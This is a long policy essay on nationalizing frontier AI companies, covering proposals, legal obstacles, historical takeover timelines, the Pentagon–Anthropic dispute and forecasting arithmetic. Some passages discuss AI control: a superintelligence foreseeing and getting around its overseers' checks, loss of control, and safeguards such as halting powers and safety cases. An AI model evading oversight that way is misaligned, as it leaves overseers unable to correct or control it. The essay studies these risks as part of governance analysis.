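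The case for a public share doesn't depend on AI becoming superintelligent. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, points out that taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI and will bear many of the social costs. But the size of the payments depends partly on the assumption, because share prices reflect what investors expect AI to do. Sanders says the public can't lose money even if the bubble bursts. That is true in that the public wouldn't have paid for the shares, but an 80% drop in their value would reduce the annual payment to about $200.

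The plan also faces a legal objection. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that seizing half a company's stock is a taking of private property, whatever Congress calls it, so the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for cable equipment. If courts agreed, the government would have to pay about $7 trillion. Borrowing that at 4% would cost $280 billion a year and use up four fifths of the planned payments.

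Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will retake Congress in 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Supporters would still have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. Trump has also shown interest in a public stake, but not a 50% stake.

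### Two cases that work if AI disappoints

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and argues that the government should take full ownership of the companies. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get no compensation. He sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

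Ackerman quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he doesn't rely on that estimate. He thinks the companies are too untrustworthy to keep AI whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he says outsiders can't tell which they are doing. But a dangerous machine might justify an emergency seizure, while fraud is normally a matter for prosecutors. If the companies are worth little, confiscating them would leave the public with their running costs. Somin's objection to taking half of the stock applies even more strongly to taking all of it.

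In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders start from the possibility that AI companies fail. They note that models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. They argue that if investors give up on the companies, the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing centers like public utilities. They call the goal of replacing people with AGI "fanciful" and want the laboratories to make AI useful instead.

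Their proposal makes the most sense if the assumption is false, since investors would be unlikely to abandon companies that were about to outperform every other organization. The condition hasn't been met so far. The two companies' revenue has grown quickly, although both were still losing money in June 2026. The plan also has an internal tension, because Schneier and Sanders think the companies' talented staff are a large part of what is worth saving, but they would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects leave.

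Governments could also address most of these concerns without a takeover. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

| Concern | Measure short of nationalization | What it would leave unsolved |
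|---|---|---|
| Theft | Compulsory security standards, with government help | Companies still decide what to build |
| Job losses | Warren's levy | Companies can replace workers as fast as they like |
| Corporate power | Golden shares | Officials can block decisions but not set goals |
| Waste | Shared public computing centers | Companies may keep duplicating training runs |
| Public share of profits | Nonvoting shares, or a stake of 5–10% | Smaller payments and little or no say |
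| Collapse of the companies | Conversion to nonprofits or university centers | Nobody guarantees the money to run them |

### A public owner is also a group of humans

If AI becomes more capable than any group of humans, it becomes more capable than the agency that owns it and the Congress that oversees the agency. Under the superiority argument, nationalization would bring superintelligence under public control, but the argument's premise makes such control doubtful. The Liberty Pear mentions in passing that control may be impossible and leaves the subject for another time. Harris and Harris also accept this possibility and say it should be a huge factor in national strategy.

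The problem applies to private ownership too, because a company is also a group of humans. It counts against every plan to build superintelligence first and supervise it afterwards, and supports Aguirre's proposal not to build it.

People sometimes control experts more capable than themselves. The trustees of a pension fund can supervise a manager who knows far more about investing because they can compare the manager's results with those of competitors, ask another expert for advice and replace a manager who cheats. A superintelligence might foresee such checks and get around them. Merging all the laboratories would also remove the competitors whose AI might expose the superintelligence's mistakes, unless the government kept several independently trained systems to check one another.

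There is a better reply. Ownership matters *before* AI surpasses its owner, while people can still understand and change it. The owner decides which aims to train into the AI, which tests it must pass and when to stop. A government might choose different aims from a company that has to satisfy its shareholders. That is a good reason to care who owns the laboratories, but it works only under four conditions:

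- The government takes control early enough to make these decisions.
- Lawmakers agree on aims and state them precisely enough for engineers to use. "Serve the public" doesn't tell an AI what to do when two groups of citizens want opposite things.
- Training gives the AI those aims so reliably that they last as it improves and helps to design its successors. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this an unsolved problem that researchers may not solve within the next few years.
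- Officials are willing to stop if the tests go badly, even when a rival seems close.

The third condition can matter more than who owns the AI. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 100 under public ownership and 70 under private ownership, and an uncontrolled one is worth nothing. If private companies have an 80% chance of keeping control, private development is worth 56 on average, so public ownership is better only if the government's chance of keeping control is above 56%. If losing control is instead a disaster worth −100, the government's chance must be above 68%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rushed national project could be worse than private development even if voters would use a controlled AI much better than companies would.

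### The case against government control

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. He argues that in a market, many companies try different ideas and find out which ones work, whereas officials would have to choose the companies, designs and uses in advance. He also sees government ownership as a threat to free speech because AI is an information technology. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

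Thierer's case is strongest if the assumption is false. If AI remains a tool with thousands of uses, nobody can know in advance which uses are best. But if one system could soon outperform every company, competition might decide little except who builds it first, and a mistake might be irreversible. His concern about freedom, however, becomes more serious as AI gets more capable.

His objection also applies less to some forms of public ownership than to others. A government that holds nonvoting shares doesn't choose which models a company builds. But, as Sidley notes, it gains a reason to regulate the company gently, because strict rules would reduce the value of its investment. Foreign customers might also object. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus, who expects other countries to distrust a partly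 state-owned American AI company the way the United States distrusts the Chinese company Huawei.

A single government project would concentrate power more than any shareholding. A few companies already control frontier AI, but they don't have an army or a police force. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A government whose AI could do the work of soldiers, analysts and censors would need far less cooperation. If it had also banned private frontier development, no other organization in the country would have comparable AI.

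Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals have good reason to stop a country that seems about to gain a monopoly on power through superintelligence. They have almost as much reason to stop a country they expect to lose control of its AI, since that would endanger everyone. They could ruin training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centers. Harris and Harris want the national project they describe to disrupt similar projects by America's adversaries, which could provoke this response.

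This objection depends on the assumption as much as the superiority argument does, because rivals would be very unlikely to bomb data centers to prevent a six-month lead in office software. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance should expect rivals to believe it too.

But the objection is more to a race for dominance than to public ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues say private companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects", and rivals could sabotage those too. A government takeover might make America's intentions look more threatening, but it could also help with two measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them. That transparency is hard to combine with the secrecy needed to prevent theft.

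### The safeguards a single project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't argue for or against a centralized project but asks how to make one less dangerous. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven safeguards:

- Staff must report dangerous capabilities quickly, with protection for whistleblowers and a formal way to dissent.
- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and the president can too.
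- A civilian board of technical experts has the legal power to forbid new training runs and risky uses of a model.
- Auditors examine the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitical division tracks rivals and prepares for crises such as a military threat, the theft of a model or a power grab inside the project.
- A verification project develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
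- The board sets limits on how much AI research the project hands over to AI.

A supermajority of the board would have to approve each major step, such as starting a large training run, letting staff use the new model, or giving the model access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. This approach comes from nuclear power, where designers have to show that a reactor should suffer a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

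Nobody can yet make a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A pause would make the aim of being first harder to achieve. A single project would at least have no domestic competitor to overtake it during a pause, whereas Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer gets ahead. Foreign competitors could still catch up, so the verification project matters.

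Some of the safeguards create risks. Letting anyone on the technical staff stop a training run would also let a saboteur stop one. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. The board might also be hard to staff, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had never heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

The largest gap is political, because the board would judge whether a model is safe to build and use, but not what the government does with it. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her study. Harris and Harris propose something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent anyone from using superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so copying that system would leave the decision with one person.

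## How long past government takeovers took

Public ownership can shape an AI's aims only if the government takes control early enough. The United States has taken over private industries several times, mostly during wars or other crises, and those cases give a rough idea of how long it takes to get from the decision to working government control. Legal control begins when a law or order puts the government in charge, and working control begins when the government's own managers or staff direct the daily work.

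### Six cases

The table uses the dates of the proclamations, statutes and agency announcements themselves. The intervals in brackets run from the decision.

| Case | Decision | Legal control | Working control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | December 26, 1917 | December 28, 1917 (2 days) | May 1918 (about 5 months) |
| Manhattan Project | June 17, 1942 | August 13, 1942 (57 days) | September 17, 1942 (92 days) |
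| Atomic Energy Commission, its peacetime successor | October 3, 1945 | August 1, 1946 (302 days) | January 1, 1947 (455 days) |
| Steel mills | April 8, 1952 | The same night | Never |
| Airport security | November 19, 2001 | February 17, 2002 (90 days) | November 19, 2002 (365 days) |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 5, 2008 | September 6, 2008 (1 day) | September 7, 2008 (2 days) |

In late 1917, a few months after the United States entered the First World War, freight jammed the eastern ports and rail yards. Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads without a new law, because a 1916 army spending act allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime. Almost three months later, Congress settled how to pay the owners. The railroads' own officers kept the trains running under orders from Washington until May 1918, when federal managers replaced the company presidents.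 The government returned the railroads in March 1920, having lost more than $1 billion.

The Manhattan Project was a new organization rather than a takeover, since no atomic bomb business existed. Franklin Roosevelt feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he sped up research in October 1941 and approved full-scale construction under the army in June 1942. He relied on wartime powers and on money that most members of Congress knew nothing about. General Leslie Groves took command three months after the June decision, but the first test explosion came almost three years after that.

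Peacetime control took longer to arrange. Harry Truman asked Congress for an atomic energy law in October 1945, and members argued for ten months, largely over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs. Five months later, a civilian commission replaced the army and left contractors running the main sites. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 so that private companies could own reactors.

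Of these takeovers, only the steel seizure failed. During the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that was due to begin in a few hours. He cited no statute, only his powers as president. The secretary told the company presidents to keep running the mills, so their operations changed little. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful, 55 days after it began. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

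Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed some seizures of property at the time. The government told the court that the act's procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it, which counted against Truman. A president who seized an AI company after Congress had voted down a nationalization bill would have a similar problem.

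Private contractors ran the airport checkpoints that the hijackers passed through on September 11, 2001. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration 69 days later. The new agency took over the airlines' screening contracts after three months. By the one-year deadline, it had hired more than 40,000 screeners and replaced the contractors at all but five airports. Federal staff still do most of the screening.

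Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, were close to collapse in the summer of 2008. A law passed on July 30 allowed a new regulator to put them into conservatorship, in which a government agency runs a company without owning all of it. Officials told the chief executives of the plan on September 5, the boards consented, and by September 7 both companies had new leaders. The Treasury promised up to $200 billion and received the right to buy 79.9% of the shares. The conservatorship was supposed to be temporary but was still in place more than 15 years later.

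### What made some takeovers fast

Legal control took two days or less in three cases. The government acted under a statute in two of these and lost the third in court. The table omits some of the preparation, since Congress had passed the railroad clause 16 months before Wilson used it and the mortgage law 38 days before the conservatorship. Without a suitable law, the lead time includes the time Congress takes to pass one, which was 69 days after the 2001 attacks and ten months for atomic energy. It could be much shorter in a severe enough crisis, as in 1933, when Congress passed an emergency banking law in a single day.

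Governments gained working control fastest where they kept the existing staff. The mortgage companies' employees came to work on Monday and did the same jobs for new bosses. Taking over airport security took a year because the government replaced almost everyone.

Six cases are a small sample, and most happened in wartime or just after a disaster, when courts and legislators tend to give presidents more freedom to act. These cases probably understate how long an ordinary takeover would take.

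### What a government would have to take over

An AI company's most valuable asset is its models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights are stored as files, so a government could transfer them to its own computers within hours or days. But unlike a steel mill, weights can be copied, so a government that wanted sole control would also have to find and secure every other copy. And since a model can lose much of its value within months, the government would soon need a newer one.

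Training that model takes chips and data centers, which often belong to someone else. The Cairo Review describes control over frontier models as a triangle of laboratories, cloud companies and governments, and cites a 2026 dispute over Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards, and the government then got access to the model temporarily restricted, although nobody had settled which agency had that authority. Stopping a release is therefore much quicker than running a laboratory, which would require the government to take over the company's cloud contracts or commandeer the chips.

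Staff are the hardest part of a company to transfer. The government can take the company's property, but the researchers can resign, and competitors at home or abroad would gladly hire them. Some already dislike this kind of pressure. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors. They might not quit, though, and generous pay might keep many of them. In its discussion of China, The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

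Secrecy adds further delay. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A government project could use companies that already have clearance, but it would also need to clear individual researchers, many of whom aren't American citizens.

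### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A president who wanted to act without Congress would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act. It lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work, and control how materials, services and facilities are distributed when national defense requires it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use this second power to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would come close to banning private frontier development without changing who owns the companies. She adds that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

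The Defense Production Act works quickly when the government wants something a company can readily make. On March 27, 2020, Trump invoked it to get ventilators from General Motors, and the government signed a contract with the company 12 days later. General Motors had already begun preparing, so the order may have saved little time.

It is less clear whether the act can force a company to change its product. Ordering more access to Claude is like ordering more steel, but a Claude without its usual limits is something Anthropic doesn't sell. Commerce Department rules let companies reject orders for items they don't supply or from buyers who won't accept their regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that both exceptions apply, and that being forced to retrain a model to give different answers is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

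The act also no longer allows a president to seize property. Truman declined to use that power, and Congress let it expire in 1953. A clause in the 1948 draft law still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but the clause covers "articles or materials", which may not include software.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing the act in February 2026. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use of Claude but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two or face either use of the act or designation as a supply-chain risk.

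When Anthropic refused, Hegseth chose the designation. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. On March 3 Hegseth made a formal finding under a 2018 supply-chain law, and the Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government has therefore tested its power to exclude a company but not its power to compel one.

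Replacing Claude took longer than the 180 days the order allowed, which ran from March 3 to August 30. By September 10, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So a determined buyer with other suppliers available needed about seven months to switch models.

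Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 and got opposite results. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. It also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the older of the two laws the government had used. The judge saw a contradiction, since using the Defense Production Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

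On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use Claude.

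On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

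The appeals court ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, while the whole steel case took 55 days. But in April the court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's order during the lawsuit, citing an active military conflict, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude while the judges deliberated. When a government wants to act quickly, whether a court pauses the takeover matters more than how soon it rules.

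### Estimated lead times

The ranges below are estimates. They add up intervals from the cases above, and none of those cases involved taking over an AI company.

| Form of nationalization | Estimated lead time | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled contract | 2 weeks to 7 months | The company obeys and the model is already installed | The Pentagon has to install the model in new classified systems |
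| Consolidation into one project | 14 to 28 months | A law in 69 days, then a year to build the organization | A law in 10 months, then 18 months of security vetting |
| Full public ownership, with the laboratories merged | 14 to 40 months | As for consolidation, while owners argue about the price | As for consolidation, after a court blocks the takeover for a year |

A compelled contract would take longer if the company had to retrain its model or if a court suspended the order.

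Paying for the companies doesn't have to delay a takeover, since Congress settled the railroads' compensation after the government had taken them over. But Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, and the valuations in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* are all above $1 trillion. Shareholders with that much at stake would fight hard in court, which is why the range for full ownership extends so far.

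The government could move much faster if it left the laboratories separate. A law modeled on the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could let a regulator replace an AI company's leaders within days and keep its staff. Congress would have to pass that law first, so a takeover would take about two to ten months, or a few days if the law were already in place. The new leaders would, however, depend completely on researchers who hadn't chosen to work for them.

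Even voluntary oversight takes months to set up. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety controls on September 29, 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Those deadlines are three and four months after the signing, and the accord gives the government no control over what the companies build.

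## How short, middling and long timelines change the case for nationalization

A government takeover that takes two years achieves little if AI becomes more capable than the government after one. The following arithmetic, which is not a forecast, illustrates how strongly the odds of finishing in time depend on when AI reaches that point.

Suppose AI has the same chance of reaching a milestone in every year until it gets there, and the median arrival date is m years away. The probability that AI still hasn't arrived then halves every m years. A takeover with a lead time of L years finishes first with probability

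P = 2^(−L/m)

For a lead time of two years, P is 25% if the median is one year away, about 79% if it is six years away and about 94% if it is 24 years away. The table gives P for some of the lead times estimated above.

| Takeover | Lead time | Median 1 year | Median 6 years | Median 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled contract, slow case | 7 months | 67% | 93% | 98% |
| Consolidation, fast case | 14 months | 45% | 87% | 97% |
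| Illustration | 2 years | 25% | 79% | 94% |
| Full public ownership, slow case | 40 months | 10% | 68% | 91% |

The three medians loosely match forecasts of different milestones, so they aren't competing estimates of one date. The one-year median fits Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The six-year median fits AGI arriving in the early 2030s, and the 24-year median fits the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecast of 2050.

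The government's deadline for taking control depends on why it wants control. If it wants to choose an AI's aims, it probably has to be in charge before AI does most of the research on its own successors, so the SAR date matters most. If it wants to share out the profits of automation, it may have until AI replaces large numbers of workers.

Assuming that AI has the same chance of arriving each year is a simplification. If it were certain to arrive between six and 18 months from now, the median could still be one year, but a government takeover that took three months would always finish before AI arrived, and one that took two years would never finish in time.

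Finishing first also doesn't make a takeover beneficial. P is only an upper limit on the chance that early control does any good.

### One to three years

Government control looks most urgent if a SAR is a year or two away. A company in a close race has little reason to stop and check its work, and anyone who stole a SAR would get a research staff as well as a product. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, who wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the next year will matter greatly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

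If the short timelines are right, it is probably too late for public ownership. A new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if consolidation took only 14 months from then, including the time to pass a law, the project wouldn't be ready until March 2028.

Trump would also have to sign the law, or Congress would have to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so even if the Democrats were united, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

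An unfinished takeover could be worse than none, because researchers would spend the critical year adjusting to new contracts, computer systems and perhaps jobs. Moving models between organizations would also create opportunities for spies. Officials would be new to the work too, since no national government is publicly known to run a frontier AGI project.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests an alternative to nationalization that he considers especially suitable for short timelines. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host government would set the safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. It could still block a dangerous product, require staff vetting or halt development until a company met its standards.

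The main advantage of Bostrom's model is that governments could start using it at once, because it relies on existing company and property law. A new international agency could take years or decades to set up. Bostrom thought in 2025 that the world was already close to his model, and it moved closer in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading.

Bostrom also expects foreign shareholders to make conflict less likely. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American AI company would lose money if China sabotaged the company's data centers. But he accepts that China would probably keep its own AI projects, because Washington might refuse to export the best AI however many shares China held.

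Bostrom's case that open investment is fairer than nationalization is weaker. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. A project that Americans owned equally would score 0.96 worldwide, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But nationalization is more equal if we compare how much the top 1% own. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, while if Americans shared a project equally, no 1% of humanity could own more than about 24% of it.

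Bostrom's protections for investors also create problems. He suggests placing data centers in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the data centers stop if too many governments withhold approval. Spreading an AI's weights across several countries gives thieves more places to steal them. Investors might also be unable to tell a genuine safety shutdown from a disguised seizure, which could make officials slow to order a shutdown. And the promise not to interfere may be hard to believe after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

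Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, which commanders run by judgment rather than by rules. He therefore recommends unusually close contact between company and government, such as government representatives inside the company, a permanent oversight board or regular meetings with a task force of senior officials.

Once officials have that much access, governments may take control before AI surpasses them, without nationalizing any companies. The US government owns no shares in most of its large weapons makers, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own staff in their factories and limits what they can export. It could treat AI companies the same way. Demanding a say in a few critical decisions is much easier than buying companies worth over a trillion dollars, and protecting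 national security is already the government's job.

This argument assumes that officials notice in time what is happening. They could easily miss it if the strongest models exist only inside the companies and the milestone is a year away. Bostrom acknowledges that control through a few meetings also depends heavily on who attends them.

On a short timeline, the people who would control nationalized AI are already known. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so a nationalization completed in 2027 or 2028 would give his administration control of AI. Someone who supports public ownership in principle could reasonably oppose nationalizing AI then for that reason.

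### Four to ten years

If the median forecast is six years, a two-year takeover would probably finish in time. The government could write a careful law, train inspectors and let them practice on weaker AI. It might not need to take ownership, because it would have time to try milder measures first.

This is when soft nationalization is most plausible. A government worried about cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese access to AI needs to control a few uses of the technology, but has little reason to run a homework tutor or a tax program. Officials could start with reporting rules and security standards, then vet staff, restrict customers and ration computing power if their concerns grew. They would turn to full ownership only as a last resort, partly because it would provoke years of lawsuits and disrupt companies such as Google, whose AI laboratory is closely tied to the rest of its business.

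Such a build-up might take two to five years, since most politicians still plan for today's security problems rather than for superintelligence. There would be enough time for it under a six-year median timeline, but not under a one-year median.

A government that believed superintelligence would decide the country's future would probably find a way around the lawsuits and costs that would deter it from full nationalization if it saw AI as one industry among many. Even without full nationalization, if officials choose AI companies' staff, customers and training runs, the result may differ from nationalization mainly in who receives the profits.

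Soft nationalization is also harder for voters to judge, because the executive can issue many of the contracts and security directives on its own, and each can look minor. By contrast, Congress would have to debate and pass The Liberty Pear's plan for a federal laboratory.

A middling timeline also gives allied countries time to build a joint project. One precedent is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member countries owned shares, and their votes depended mostly on how much they invested in the network and used it. The American member was Comsat, which Congress had authorized in 1962 as a company with private shareholders. Intelsat began work under interim agreements in 1964, but the permanent ones took effect only in 1973.

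An AI version could begin with an interim agreement too. The allies might pay for data centers together, hire existing companies to run them and vote on large training runs. Allies have bargaining power because American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on the Dutch machines used to make them. No president could direct the project alone, which would reduce the danger of a power grab.

An allied project would still have rivals. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing satellite network, and Bostrom points out that a joint AI project would not by itself prevent competition. Employing staff from many countries would also make the project's secrets harder to keep. Bostrom prefers to include private shareholders because wealthy and influential investors would resist if the host country tried to seize the project.

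With several years available, a government could also decide in advance what evidence would make it act. For example, outside auditors could regularly estimate how much AI had sped up research at each company. A company would have to accept government help with security once its research reached 1.5 times the old pace, and a regulator could stop its training runs at three times. This would let the government avoid basing a takeover on a forecast that might be wrong by decades.

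METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to apply such a rule. METR estimated that the speed-up was plausibly between 1.3 and 3, so the same evidence could place the company below the lower threshold or at the upper one. It therefore makes sense to tie minor, reversible steps to the low thresholds and to require several kinds of evidence for the drastic steps. A company might also hide its progress, so the auditors would need access to unreleased models.

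Some of these ideas are already circulating in Washington. Lau and colleagues describe an effort by Representative Lori Trahan to rewrite a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models. Together, the two proposals would let the government track recursive self-improvement and block dangerous deployments without public ownership.

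A threshold could also be based on harm rather than capability. Ackerman mocks Anthropic for wanting regulators to block a model only above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Harm is easier to explain to voters than research speed, but a rule triggered only by actual harm would come too late for an AI that nobody can stop.

Triggers fail if they leave too little time to respond. Lifland and colleagues think that AI could go from being a superhuman AI researcher to surpassing top experts in nearly every field within months. If so, a government that began a two-year takeover at the first milestone would not finish before the second. The regulator therefore needs staff and legal powers before the trigger is met.

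### More than ten years

If the median arrival date is 24 years away and the chance of arrival is the same every year, the average wait is about 35 years, because some of the possible dates are much later than the median. A government that took over AI companies now would have to run them for a generation before the event that justified the takeover.

On a long timeline, the yearly losses from state ownership matter more than the speed of the takeover. Suppose being in control in time is worth 10, the upheaval of a two-year takeover subtracts 3, and each year of state ownership before superhuman AI arrives subtracts 0.5 because products improve more slowly. On average, the takeover is worth −0.7 if the median arrival time is one year, 1.5 if it is six years and −9.9 if it is 24 years. These values are invented, and the last result is sensitive to the yearly loss. If that loss is only 0.1,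 the takeover is worth about 3 in the 24-year case. But the example shows why the case for nationalization can be strongest on a middling timeline, since on a short one the government causes the upheaval and usually finishes too late, and on a long one state ownership slows product improvement for decades.

Nobody could also know who would be in charge, because Americans will hold six presidential elections before 2050. A law that gives one careful administration control of AI gives its successors the same control, and any of them could drop the safeguards.

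Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest on this timeline. By resilience, they mean preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that restricting who can have AI is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. For example, if the only protection against AI-designed cyberattacks is that one laboratory guards its model, a single leak removes that protection. The leak would do much less harm if hospitals and banks had spent ten years using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses.

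"AI as Normal Technology" recommends reporting rules for incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software developers, who want to adopt AI. It also favors competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one, but acknowledges that these last three measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Whether to adopt those three depends on the timeline. If superintelligence is decades away, the gains from open competition could build up and defenders would have time to adapt. If it is one year away, openly releasing a model that can do AI research would be almost impossible to undo.

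Early public ownership still has some advantages on a long timeline. AI companies may later become too rich and influential to challenge, and a stake bought before their values rise further would cost less. The government could also learn how to run AI projects while mistakes do less harm.

The government could get much of this experience without taking over a company. Kim compares AI with hydroelectric power on the Tennessee River. President Wilson began building a dam and factories there during the First World War, and in 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam. Congress refused, and in 1933 it created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public company that sells electricity. A public computing company could serve universities and small businesses alongside private data centers, and would be useful even if AI never surpassed a human organization.

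Waiting also does less harm when the date is far away. If the government waits five years before starting a two-year takeover, its chance of finishing before that date falls from 94% to 82% with a 24-year median, and from 79% to 45% with a six-year median. A government that believes in the long timeline therefore has more time to gather evidence, provided that it would notice if it was wrong.

### How policy moves the date

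All these calculations treat the timeline as fixed, but government policy can change it. A state project that pooled the country's chips and researchers to win a race might shorten it. If the project halved a six-year median to three years, the chance of completing a two-year takeover in time would fall from 79% to 63%. The threat of a takeover could also make companies hurry to finish first, or slow them down by scaring off investors.

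The same project could instead stop without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would delay its arrival and give officials more time to write rules, hire staff and improve security.

The table shows how much a complete pause at the start would improve a two-year takeover's chance of finishing first.

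| Median without a pause | No pause | Six-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 6 years | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| 24 years | 94% | 96% | 97% |

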